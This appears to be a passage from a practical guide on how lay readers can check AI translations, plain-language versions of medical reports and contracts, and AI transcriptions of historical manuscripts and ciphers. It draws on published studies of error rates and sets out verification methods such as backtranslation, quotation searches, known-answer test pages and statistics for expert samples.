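The sample contained an unusually large share of difficult passages, so these checks would probably find fewer errors in an ordinary text. Disagreement among the translations was a much weaker check on its own. Metzger estimates that reviewing the 20% of translations that differed most from the others would find 40.9% of the major errors. Only about 6% of those translations would contain a major error, because such errors were rare and most differences were harmless.

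A collector with a single leaf therefore can't conclude much from two translations, whether they agree or differ in wording. Someone with a whole book could use these checks to choose which passages to send to an expert.

### Asking other models for a score

The most effective check in Metzger's test was a form of quality estimation, in which a model receives the original and the translation and returns a score from 0 to 100. A reader who doesn't know one of the languages can still use the score.

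The results probably overstate the stronger models' performance, because the same three models also decided which translations contained errors. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, therefore judged 500 of the translations. Against those judgements, the stronger models' AUROC for separating major errors from everything else fell from 0.970 to 0.924, which is still high. The AUROC for scores from models similar to the translators fell from 0.885 to 0.789.

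Users who already translate with the strongest available model have no stronger model to check the result. They can still watch for very low scores. When at least one of the three stronger models scored a translation 60 or less, the translation had a major error 80.1% of the time. But this rule caught only 52.7% of the major errors, so the absence of a low score is weak evidence that a translation is right.

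These scores came from large language models. A small public program built to estimate translation quality ranked the Pali translations almost at random, perhaps because its developers had trained it on modern languages.

### Translating back and comparing the text

A reader who can't understand a backtranslation into the foreign language can still compare it with the original character by character. Metzger did this with a program that measures how many short sequences of letters the two Pali texts share. A word processor's document-comparison function would be enough for a few sentences.

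Comparing the hospital's English with the backtranslation shows where the texts differ, but not which differences matter. The hospital's text has "hold the" where the backtranslation has "keep taking", and "have a chance to speak with" where the backtranslation has "talk to". An English speaker can tell that only the first change is dangerous, but a patient who doesn't know English may think the second is more serious because it is longer.

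A user could look for missing names and numbers, which should normally survive both translations. He could also ask another model to explain the difference in Chinese for each part that changed. This still relies on a model, but the question is much more specific.

If the model reproduces a famous prayer from memory, the match will look perfect even if the English was bad. Metzger told the model not to reconstruct the original, but it might do so anyway.

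### Looking up each word

A word-by-word gloss translates each word of the original separately. The reader can check it in a dictionary, which doesn't depend on a model's prediction of what the sentence means. None of these experiments tested this check, but it would expose one of the museum's mistranslations, which rendered "Había varias pantallas chicas" as "There were several girls in glasses." A dictionary would show that "pantallas" means "screens", not "glasses".

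| Había | varias | pantallas | chicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| there were | several | screens | small, or girls |

A reader who looks up the four words will find that "screens" is missing from the translation and that nothing in the Spanish means "glasses". A reader who accounts for every word in both texts will also find invented phrases and omitted negatives.

Dictionaries list many words under a different form from the one in the text. "Había", for example, is under "haber". The reader can ask a model for the dictionary form of each word, but should read the entry themselves, because a model may choose meanings that fit its own translation. Old texts may need a historical dictionary, since a modern German one will not list the pilgrim's "vnd", an old spelling of "und".

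A dictionary does not show which meaning the writer intended. If the patient looks up "hold", he will find "keep" among its meanings and may conclude that the dangerous translation is right. To catch this error, he would need to know how American doctors use the word.

Looking up words one at a time also misses grammatical errors. In Latin, "canis virum mordet" means the dog bites the man, and "canem vir mordet" means the man bites the dog. The words in both sentences have the same three dictionary entries, and only the endings show who bites whom. The reader could look up the endings in a grammar table, which is practical for one important sentence but not for a whole charter.

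### When the transcription is wrong

If the translation was made from an AI transcription, these checks may compare it only with the transcription, not with the page. Metzger warns that a translation can smooth over a difficult construction in the original without telling the reader. It can hide a misread word in the same way.

Scribes of the pilgrim's time often wrote a tall s that looks much like an f. A model could therefore misread "insel", the German for "island", as "infel", an old word for a bishop's mitre. A translation model would probably still write "island", because the pilgrim's sentence describes something 300 miles wide. The English would be right, but it would hide the transcription error, which might also occur elsewhere.

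In a list of a bishop's possessions, "mitre" would make sense. Every model that translated the faulty transcription would write "mitre", a historical dictionary would confirm that meaning for "infel", and translating the English back into German could produce "infel" again. None of these checks would reveal that the original list included an island.

To guard against this, the reader should give each model the image rather than another model's transcription. All the models could still misread the letter, so if the word is important, the reader should also compare the letter's shape with others in the manuscript. An f usually has a bar that crosses the stem, while a tall s has at most a small stroke on the left.

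## Checking a plain-language version of a technical text

A patient with a specialist's report in his own language can compare any sentence in it with an AI's plain-language version. But he may not know what the technical terms mean, or which words the doctor chose with care. Readers of contracts or scientific papers can have the same difficulty.

### How one sentence can go wrong

Suppose the report says, "A 5 mm nodule in the right upper lobe is likely benign; repeat CT at 12 months if the patient is at high risk." A nodule is a small rounded spot, and "high risk" means a high risk of lung cancer, for example from heavy smoking. The table shows a faithful plain version and three faulty ones.

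| Version | What the patient reads |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The 5 mm spot in your right lung is probably harmless. If you are at high risk of lung cancer, have another scan in 12 months. |
| Condition dropped | The 5 mm spot in your right lung is probably harmless. Have another scan in 12 months. |
| Claim widened | Spots in the lung are probably harmless. If you are at high risk of lung cancer, have another scan in 12 months. |
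| Uncertainty turned into fact | The 5 mm spot in your right lung is harmless. If you are at high risk of lung cancer, have another scan in 12 months. |

All four read well. If the condition is left out, a low-risk patient may have a scan he doesn't need. A heavy smoker who reads that the spot is harmless may skip a scan he does need.

A plain-language version of a contract can also leave out a condition. A lease might let the tenant leave after six months "on two months' written notice, provided that no rent is outstanding". If the plain version mentions only the six months and the notice, a tenant who owes a week's rent may wrongly think she can leave.

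### Errors in simplified medical reports

*Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which AI rewrote radiology reports for patients. Across 13 of the studies, an estimated 7.2% of the rewrites contained an error, such as inaccurate, missing or invented information. Two studies counted clinically significant errors and found them in 0.9% of reports (38 of 4,037). The studies varied widely, and most used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so these rates are only a rough guide to current models.

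Doctors can view simplified reports less favourably than these rates suggest. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports* (Magni, Pavan and colleagues, 2026), 20 physicians assessed ten reports that ChatGPT-4 had cut to 50 words. They found no major clinical errors, but called the AI version potentially misleading in 10.5% of their 200 evaluations. Patients who did not know which version was which preferred the AI's to the radiologist's in 63.3% of 2,965 comparisons.

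Some errors are omissions that a patient could find by comparing the two texts. *Assessing the ability of large language models to simplify lumbar spine imaging* describes three GPT-4 versions of spine reports that did not say where the spinal canal was narrowed, and two others that left out earlier surgery. Other errors are hard to spot without medical knowledge. In an example from *Simplifying radiology reports with large language models*, the report described liver metastases, which are tumours that have spread to the liver from elsewhere, but the model named a cancer that starts in the liver. A patient who found "liver metastases" in the report might think "liver cancer" was a fair simplification.

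Patients' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have understood. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients felt confident that they understood the original reports and 98% that they understood the summaries, but radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the findings very or extremely well. Alabed and colleagues note that the studies they reviewed asked people how well they understood the reports but did not test their understanding.

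Readers' ratings of a summary can differ from how well they understand it. *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which readers rated AI and human summaries of health research similarly but understood the AI ones less well. In *RELAY*'s own study, 50 laypeople answered comprehension questions better after questioning a chatbot and reading a summary tailored to them than after reading a standard expert-written one. However, everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The study also found that tailoring could introduce unsupported claims.

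### When "possibly" becomes "is"

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models change the degree of certainty in a text. In one case, a radiology report listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible cause of a chest finding, and the model Qwen3-8B rewrote the sentence to state that the disease was the cause.

Five models simplified single sentences from chest X-ray reports for patients, and between 12.5% and 26.8% of the results were either more certain or less certain than the original. Another model compared the certainty of the two versions. In a separate check, its judgements matched people's average judgement better than a typical person's did. The researchers chose half the sentences because they contained words such as "suggests", so the rate in ordinary reports is probably lower. When the models rewrote whole sets of findings, certainty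 changed in only 2% to 5% of the sentences compared. Most models added certainty more often than they removed it.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased medical sentences, 20% sounded more certain than the original after one paraphrase and 40% did after five. A patient who finds a plain version too difficult should therefore ask for a new version based on the original report rather than a simpler rewrite of the plain version.

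Instructing a model to preserve the meaning helps only partly. Belem and colleagues found that when models rewrote scientific findings as news, telling them to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty reduced the share of changed sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%. They did not test legal texts, where "may" often grants permission rather than expressing doubt, so these rates might not apply to contracts.

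### Scientific summaries that claim too much

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of widening a result. Suppose the patients in a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) improved. A summary could widen that result by:

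- dropping the limits on who benefited, as in "OCD patients benefit from CBT"
- changing the past tense to the present, so that a result from one study sounds permanent
- turning the result into advice, as in "CBT should be recommended for OCD patients"

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the 100 AI summaries contained one, first when the prompt was a simple request and then when it included an instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

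| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The instruction worsened the results for three of these four models. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in those by medical experts.

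Some of these changes would not mislead readers, because even a change of tense counts. The researchers did not judge whether the broader claims were true. The newest models they tested date from early 2025.

Lay readers may also take a broad claim more literally than its author would. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 192 laypeople and 240 experts to rate unqualified conclusions such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople found these claims more credible than most scientists did, and thought they applied to more people.

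Giving the model the whole paper is safer than giving it only the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a model usually rated the main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion section, where researchers tend to explain the limits of their findings. The study covered one model and a small set of journals.

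### Seeing the source and judging against it

Putting the original beside the plain version seems an obvious safeguard, and Alabed and colleagues report that patients want to see both. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can use the original to judge the quality of a new version. They told 306 participants that software had translated an English text into Chinese and back. ChatGPT-4 had actually paraphrased the text to make it easier to read, so the task was close to checking a plain-language version. For some participants, a researcher had then restored content lost in the paraphrase.

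Each participant saw two texts beside their sources and rated the quality of each text compared with its source, from 1 to 7. Some participants had simple stories, and others had passages from a 19th-century translation of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, with sentences averaging 72 words. The table also shows word overlap, the share of all distinct content words in the two texts that appear in both.

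| Source | Version | Word overlap with source | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Easier to read | 0.38 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | More faithful | 0.71 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Easier to read | 0.14 | 5.21 |
| *Meditations* | More faithful | 0.45 | 5.23 |

People rated the more faithful versions of the stories higher. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost equally, although the more faithful one again kept much more of the source.

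The study used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers collected ratings for the two versions at different times. They also asked for a single overall rating, so some people may have noticed the missing content but cared more about the easier wording. People who search for errors might do better at noticing problems.

Readers can compare a plain-language version with its source, but to judge it they need to know which differences matter. Suppose a spine report mentions "grade 2 anterolisthesis" and the plain version says that a bone has slipped slightly. The patient can easily find the phrase in the report, but he can't tell whether "slightly" is fair until he learns that grade 2 means a slip of roughly a quarter to a half of the depth of the bone below. He could find that definition in a medical reference work, but not by rereading the report.

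### Source passages or an AI's explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of helping people check AI answers. They gave 162 people answers about three popular science articles on threatened animals. The answers covered details such as where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of each answer, and the third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

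The last row of the table is calculated from the published averages, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong in each group.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted (calculated) | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |

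The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but they handled errors differently. People with AI explanations accepted nearly every correct answer and most of the wrong ones. They were as confident in their judgements as the other groups. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer.

The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A patient who asks a chatbot why its summary is right makes much the same request. It may help to also ask why the summary might be wrong. Irons and colleagues cite evidence that explanations covering both sides can reduce overreliance, though not eliminate it.

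For short facts such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate, but for lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations and somewhat more accurate than those with three paragraphs. A few passages are therefore a good way to check a single fact, but checking a claim about a whole report requires reading more of it. The participants could also understand the articles, whereas a patient may not understand the passage he finds.

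### Finding the sentence behind each claim

A patient can get similar passages from a chatbot, but he has to make sure that they are real:

1. He asks the model to list each claim in the plain version with the exact sentence it comes from, copied word for word.
2. He searches the original for four or five consecutive words from each quotation. A search for the whole sentence may fail because of a line break or hyphen.
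3. He reads the sentences before and after each one he finds.
4. He marks those sentences in the original, then looks at what remains unmarked.

The search exposes invented quotations, and the sentences around a real quotation may contain a condition that the model left out. The unmarked sentences in the original show what the plain version omits, such as the earlier surgery missing from the plain-language spine reports. Some omissions are harmless, but the patient can ask about any he doesn't understand.

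A quotation may be genuine and still not support the claim. A search would find the sentence about liver metastases in the paper even if the plain version wrongly called them liver cancer. In a contract, the meaning of a sentence may depend on a definition several pages away. If the lease defines "rent" to include service charges, the tenant needs that definition as well as the sentence about leaving, so she should search the lease for every use of "rent".

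If the document is a scan, the reader should check the quotation against the image too.

### Listing numbers, negations and conditions

Numbers and small words can change the meaning of a technical sentence, and a reader can list them without understanding the rest. Suppose the plain version of the lung report reads: "You have a small spot in your right lung. It is harmless, but you should have another scan in 12 months."

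| | Report | Plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 5 mm (size), 12 months (next scan) | 12 months (next scan) |
| Negations | None | None |
| Conditions | If at high risk | None |
| Words of doubt | Likely | None |

The list shows that the size, the condition and the doubt have all disappeared. It helps to note what each number refers to, because a summary can keep the right figures but attach them to the wrong things. In *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), for example, some summaries were largely accurate but gave wrong dates or put events in the wrong order.

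The reader should make the lists without the model's help, since the model may miss the same condition twice. Searching for "if", "unless", "except", "only" and "provided" will find many conditions, and searching for "no", "not" and "without" will find many negations. To find expressions of doubt, the reader can search for "may", "possible", "likely", "suggests" and "cannot exclude".

A difference between the lists is a reason to look closer, not proof of an error. "Benign" may become "not cancer", which adds a negation without changing the meaning. Doctors also write "unremarkable" to mean normal, so a negation can be part of a word. The lists will also miss some changes, such as the lost requirement that the tenant's notice be in writing. Answering the same questions from both versions, as with a translation, could reveal some of these changes.

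### Asking a professional about one sentence

These checks leave the patient with a few specific questions, which take his doctor less time to answer than checking the whole summary would. For example, he might ask, "The report recommends another scan if I am at high risk. Am I?" The report alone may not answer that, because the answer depends on his medical history.

Alabed and colleagues suggest that radiologists are best placed to check technical accuracy, while the doctor who ordered the scan can explain what the result means for the patient's care. They note that British radiology departments cannot handle large numbers of queries from patients, so that doctor is usually the more practical choice.

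A tenant could ask a housing adviser whether a disputed repair bill counts as outstanding rent. It is best to send the original sentence with the question, so the professional doesn't have to rely on the AI's wording.

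## Test pages, outside records and expert samples

Users can check an AI reading against information that the AI did not have. A doctor can compare it with the patient's medical history, and a descendant can compare the reading of a family letter with a parish register. The descendant can also test the model on a page that an expert has already transcribed. If these checks don't settle a question, he can pay someone to read the few words that matter most.

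### Testing a model on a page with a known answer

A known-answer test requires an image of a page and a correct transcription of it. The user gives the model only the image, with the same request they use for their own pages, then compares its reading with the published transcription. A word processor can mark the differences, so the collector could count errors in a script she cannot read.

The test page should resemble the user's own page in handwriting, period, type of document and image quality, and ideally be by the same writer. Codebreakers look for such pages too. Cryptiana's *Reconstruction of a Cipher used by Charles de Danzay* (2026) describes a coded paragraph in a French ambassador's 1574 letter that may have been too short to solve on its own. Sergey Ryabov worked out the cipher by finding a 1578 letter with the decoded text in the margin.

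The Newberry Library's *Newberry Transcribe* offers downloadable volunteer transcriptions of letters, diaries and business records from the 18th to 20th centuries. Volunteers make mistakes, so a difference between their transcription and the AI's reading is not always the model's error. The user should also find out whether a person made or corrected the published text. *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, mentions a project that uses AI to transcribe 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. If the collector chose a page from that project that no one had corrected, she would only be comparing one AI with another.

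A model can also pass the test without reading the page. If the page contains the opening of Genesis, the model may recognize the first words and write the rest from memory, because its training data probably included the passage many times. The training data may even include a transcription of an obscure page, if someone published one before the model was trained.

To check whether the model has memorized the text, the user can type the first line into a new conversation, without the image, and ask the model to continue. If it continues correctly, the page is useless as a test. If it fails, recall is less likely but still possible, since a longer passage might trigger it even though one line did not.

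Users can also check places where the page departs from the usual wording. Láng notes in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that early copies of the American Declaration of Independence differ in small ways, such as printing certain words as one or two. A model that is reading the page should reproduce the wording of the copy it was given. Private letters and account books are safer test pages than famous texts.

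### Why one good page is not enough

*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly a model can perform on similar documents. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to transcribe 20 cases from English court records of 1272 to 1461, written in Latin so heavily abbreviated that about half the words lack letters. Three transcriptions had a word error rate below 30%, which the researchers considered acceptable. Six had rates between 32% and 94%, two were blank, and nine contained lines that are not in the manuscript.

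Half of the cases were of average difficulty for a trained reader, and the other half had unusual subjects or difficult handwriting. All three acceptable transcriptions came from the difficult half, so a page that looks easy to an expert may not be easy for a model.

Word error rates also varied widely between cases from the same roll, a set of parchment sheets sewn together. The table shows the rates for six cases from two rolls. The researchers had trained the recogniser on similar records.

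| Roll and case | Specialised recogniser | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Roll 633, first case | 9% | 27% |
| Roll 633, second case | 12% | No output |
| Roll 633, third case | 15% | Invented lines |
| Roll 734, first case | 14% | 28% |
| Roll 734, second case | 16% | Invented lines |
| Roll 734, third case | 28% | Invented lines |

Someone who tested Gemini on the first case from either roll might have trusted it with the others. Its accuracy also varied between repeated requests for the same case. The recogniser was more consistent, with error rates from 9% to 37% across all 20 cases, so a test page would have been a better guide to its performance.

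The researchers found the invented lines because those transcriptions had the wrong number of lines, which a lay user could also notice. Newer models may read these records better, but a user would still need several test pages to check whether a new model is consistent.

A model that reads a share *s* of such pages acceptably will pass *k* independent tests with probability *s*ᵏ. If it fails on half the pages, it has a 50% chance of passing one test but only a 3% chance of passing five. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass, because a model that invents text on one page of a register gives the user good reason to distrust its readings of the rest.

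### Comparing a reading with other records

Some documents contain figures that the user can check with arithmetic. Suppose a ledger lists payments of £1 4s 6d, 17s 9d and £2 3s, with a total of £4 5s 3d. (There were 12 pence in a shilling and 20 shillings in a pound.) If a model reads 17 shillings as 11, the payments add up to six shillings less than the listed total. But the clerk may have added wrongly, or the model may have changed a figure to make the sum work, so the user should have the model reread the doubtful figures from separate crops of the image.

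Dates can provide a similar check. The descendant's letter might begin "Tuesday, 14 March 1848", and a calendar confirms that this was a Tuesday. If the model had misread 14 as 11, the date would have fallen on a Saturday. But 14 March 1843 was also a Tuesday, so the weekday would still match if the model had misread the final 8 as a 3. For older letters, he also has to use the right calendar, since Britain changed its calendar in 1752.

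How much a match is worth depends on how often a wrong reading would also match:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match, if the reading is right) / P(match, if it is wrong)

Suppose the descendant thinks the date is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. A correct date will match the weekday, and a random wrong one will match one time in seven, so a match raises the odds from 9:1 to 63:1. If a rare name in the letter also appears in the village register, and a wrong reading would match by chance only one time in 1,000, odds of 9:1 become 9,000:1. A common name like "Mary Smith" might match half the time even if the reading were wrong, so a match would only double the odds.

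This reasoning requires the reading to be independent of the record. If the descendant tells the model his relatives' names, or the model finds the register online, the match may show only that the model used them. He should also decide in advance which records to search, because almost any name will turn up if he searches enough registers. Láng gives the extreme case of a journalist who claimed that evenly spaced letters in the Hebrew Bible predicted assassinations. Critics used the same method to find Abraham Lincoln and Indira Gandhi in *Moby Dick*.

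Selman, in *Secret diplomatic message deciphered after 350 years*, reports that one codebreaker and a separate team of three both solved a coded 1670 letter from the French court in 2025. The decoded text included court gossip that the Venetian ambassador had reported on the same day. This independent match is convincing because a wrong solution would be very unlikely to produce the same gossip by accident.

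A catalogue entry can rule out a reading. If an archive dates a letter to 1790 and the AI reading mentions a railway station, either the date or the reading is wrong. But the entry may not be an independent check if the cataloguer also relied on AI.

Standard formulas help users find their way around legal and church records, because handbooks print the usual phrases and show where the names belong. They are weaker evidence for individual words, because the model is also biased towards the usual phrase. In one of the medieval cases, the scribe wrote "commune" in a phrase about the common counsel of the realm, where the correct Latin is "communi". Gemini changed it to "communi" when correcting the recogniser's transcription, so a user who checked the result against a handbook would have found that it matched.

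### Why a coherent story is weak evidence

A language model is almost as likely to write a coherent story from a wrong reading as from a correct one, so coherence is very weak evidence that the reading is right.

In May 2025, *We Have a Winner in the Armstrong-Madison Encrypted Letter Contest* (AFIO, 2025) announced that a member of AFIO, an American intelligence association, had decoded a diplomat's 1808 letter. The solution was a 60-word message about French restrictions on American shipping. AFIO expressed high confidence in it, citing its grammar, period style and similarity to the diplomat's other letters. Five months later, *Decoding Armstrong's Letter* (Cryptiana, 2025) described the letter as unsolved, and the editor of James Madison's papers was asking codebreakers for help.

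AFIO did not mention using AI, but users could make the same mistake with an AI reading. The published key assigns words to 56 code numbers, nearly as many as there are words in the message, so someone could assign different words to the numbers and get an equally fluent letter on another subject. Six words in the message, including "seamen" and "examined", are not in the key. Láng warns that a theory in which each symbol stands for a word can turn any coded text into a prayer, a list of demons or a string of profanities.

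### Ciphers that one key must explain

A stricter test is possible when the same key has to explain a whole text. A codebreaker can work out the key from one part and apply it, unchanged, to another. If the key is wrong, the second part should come out as nonsense. Anyone can repeat this test, even without knowing how the codebreaker found the key.

In autumn 2026, AI solved many historical ciphers that had gone unsolved for centuries. An AFP report in The Straits Times describes one of them, an 1809 letter about the positions of French and allied troops, containing two dozen lines of symbols, numbers and letters. Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave it to GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in six hours, and he needed to learn very little about codebreaking. Church calls the solution "mechanically testable" in Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, but he still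 asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who runs the Cryptiana website, to verify it.

The test is stronger when the text is long and the key is small. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate the shortest text that can identify a key. For English, a rough version is

letters needed ≈ log₂(number of possible keys) / 3.2

In the formula, 3.2 is the predictability of English in bits per letter. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with one other letter, the formula gives about 28 letters as the length needed for a solution. *Историки ждали больше двух веков. GPT-6 Astra за 6 часов расшифровала письмо* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the 1809 cipher has 155 signs and that the model recovered most of the key. If each sign could stand for any letter, a solution would need about 230 letters. Two dozen lines of 50 signs would hold 1,200 signs, so each sign would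 occur about eight times on average.

A coded letter from a killer who called himself the Zodiac shows what happens when the text is too short. Láng describes a proposed solution that used nearly 100 signs to explain about 170 characters. By the same formula, such a key needs about 150 letters, so the text was barely long enough even without spelling mistakes. Experts rejected this solution and accepted a later one that explained all 340 characters of the letter.

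Exceptions also weaken the test. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes two ciphers by the 17th-century Scottish writer Thomas Urquhart. The shorter one has two lines of 32 numbers and follows 32 numbered petitions. Claude found that the first number gives the position of a word in the first petition, the second number the position of a word in the second, and so on. The first letters of these words spell a rhyming couplet asking God to support King Charles II. Only one position depends on a choice about how to count words.

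The longer cipher has 285 numbers and applies a similar rule to the pages of a book. The solution leaves nine letters unreadable, and from the 159th number onwards it works only if each number refers to the page before. A codebreaker who allows enough exceptions like these can make a wrong key seem to work. But in 231 of 275 readable positions, Urquhart used the first word on the page that began with the letter he needed, which is evidence that the solution was not built to fit. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security (2026) checked the most difficult part against scans of a 1652 copy and got the same nine unreadable letters.

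Codes for whole words are harder to confirm. The solvers of the 1670 letter recovered its ordinary text, but the meanings of numbers such as 97, which stand for people and places, are still partly guesswork. Selman tentatively reads 97 as "the Dutch" because that fits the history.

An ordinary AI transcription has no key that can confirm it in this way. The model can read one word correctly and invent the next, so one correct word doesn't prove that the next is right. The nearest equivalent is to compare the shapes of the marks across the page.

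### What to send to an expert

Expert transcription is slow. The two specialists who transcribed the medieval cases needed at least an hour for about 15 lines, and another 15 minutes to check each other's work. A third medievalist, who had trained mainly on other kinds of text, could take hours over a case and had to keep asking the specialists about legal abbreviations. The collector should therefore look for someone who knows her type of document as well as its language.

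She will get more from a small budget if she sends three groups of words:

- Words that other checks have flagged, such as those on which models disagree. The expert is most likely to find errors here.
- Words on which a decision depends, even if every model agrees. If the leaf's value depends on its date, the expert should read the date.
- A random sample of the rest, to estimate how many errors the other checks missed.

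Yang's *Between the Lines* tested the first approach on 50 pages of the writer Lin Yutang's notebooks, which mix Chinese and English. Three recognisers had an average character error rate of 17.84%. When people corrected only the passages where the software was least confident, the rate fell to 2.14%. In a simulation, this cost 66% less than transcribing everything by hand.

Yang's results also suggest adding unusual terms to the list. The recognisers got only 42.6% of culturally significant terms right and never read Lin's invented word "Christo-Confucian" correctly.

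The expert should receive the whole page with the chosen words marked. In the medieval court records, *i*, *n* and *m* are usually one, two and three short vertical strokes, so nobody can reliably read a row of them without context. For the random sample, the expert should read each word before seeing the AI's version, because seeing it first could influence the answer.

### What an error-free sample shows

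Suppose the expert finds no errors in the sample. If the AI misread a share *p* of the words, each randomly chosen word has a probability of 1 − *p* of being right. The probability that all *n* words are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that remains reasonably plausible, set this probability to 5% and take natural logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. Therefore

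p ≈ 3 / n

If an expert checks a sample of 300 words and finds no errors, the user can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, a sample that size would contain no errors only 4.9% of the time. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of words checked, so 30 words without errors would give a limit of about 10%, and 1,000 words about 0.3%. If the expert finds one error, the 3 becomes 4.7, which gives a limit of about 1.6% for 300 words. If the expert finds two, it becomes 6.3.

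Passing a few test pages proves little. By an exact calculation, a model that passes five tests could still fail on up to 45% of similar pages. The rule gives only a poor approximation for such small numbers.

The user should draw the sample from the page image, because a sample drawn from the AI's transcription cannot include a line that the AI left out, such as the record of a prisoner's death that Sanjurjo describes. The user can choose a random line on the image and a random word position within it, and draw again if the line has no word at that position. This sample will not include words that the AI invented, so the user should also compare the number of lines on the page with the number in the transcription.

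An expert could check 17 neighbouring lines of a medieval court record, about 300 words, more quickly than the same number of scattered words. But errors often cluster, so those lines would be a less reliable guide to the accuracy of the rest of the text.

A low error rate does not show that a particular name or date is correct, because it is an average over all the words. Suppose a transcription of 10,000 words contains 200 names, and the AI misread 50 of them and nothing else. The overall error rate is 0.5%, although a quarter of the names are wrong. A sample of 300 words would contain about six names and would show no errors about 22% of the time.

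The descendant could have an expert check a random sample of just the names. If all 60 names in a sample were correct, the error rate for names would probably be below 5%. But if his family tree depends on whether a letter says "Hannah" or "Harriet", he needs the expert to read that name.

### How archives and volunteer projects handle AI text

Archives face the same problem with far more pages. FIAT/IFTA's *Changing Sceneries, Changing Roles Part XII* (2026), a collection of papers by broadcast archivists, calls for clear labelling, a record of where each version came from, and people to validate what AI produces.

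FromThePage, a website where volunteers transcribe documents, tries to make AI text look unfinished. *AI-Assist in FromThePage* (Bastida, 2024) explains that volunteers can choose whether to use the AI draft, which begins with a warning they have to delete. The developers had asked ChatGPT to correct the output of Transkribus, a transcription service. The result read well, but many corrections were plausible and wrong, so the developers decided never to show volunteers the corrected text. Instead, they put a puzzled-face emoji wherever ChatGPT had made a change, so that volunteers would look at the image. Students who tested the feature liked having a draft but were less happy with the emoji.

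Newer models correct text better, but they can still hide errors. Zhang and colleagues found that Gemini's corrections reduced their recogniser's word error rate from 17.8% to 11.9%. In four lines they examined from a more difficult case, the recogniser had made ten errors, nine of them obvious misspellings or nonsense. Gemini's version had only four errors, but three were misleading, including a missing word. The researchers therefore advise users to read the corrected version alongside the recogniser's original output.

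Transkribus recommends that volunteers correct an AI draft with the page image beside it. Prokop (2026), in *How to run a volunteer transcription project*, says that even someone who could never read 17th-century handwriting unaided can spot a wrong letter. That is plausible when the draft contains visible nonsense, but a fluent draft would give beginners fewer clues, and the guide gives no figures for how many errors they miss. It does show that corrections can improve the software. In a project on English wills, the character error rate fell from about 11% to below 4% after the team retrained the model on lines corrected by volunteers.

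A lay user can do the same for a single page by keeping the image, the original AI reading and a list of later changes. A label might read: "Transcribed by AI on 5 December 2026. A specialist checked the names and dates. Nobody has checked the rest." Without the last sentence, a relative who inherits the file may assume that the specialist checked the whole page.
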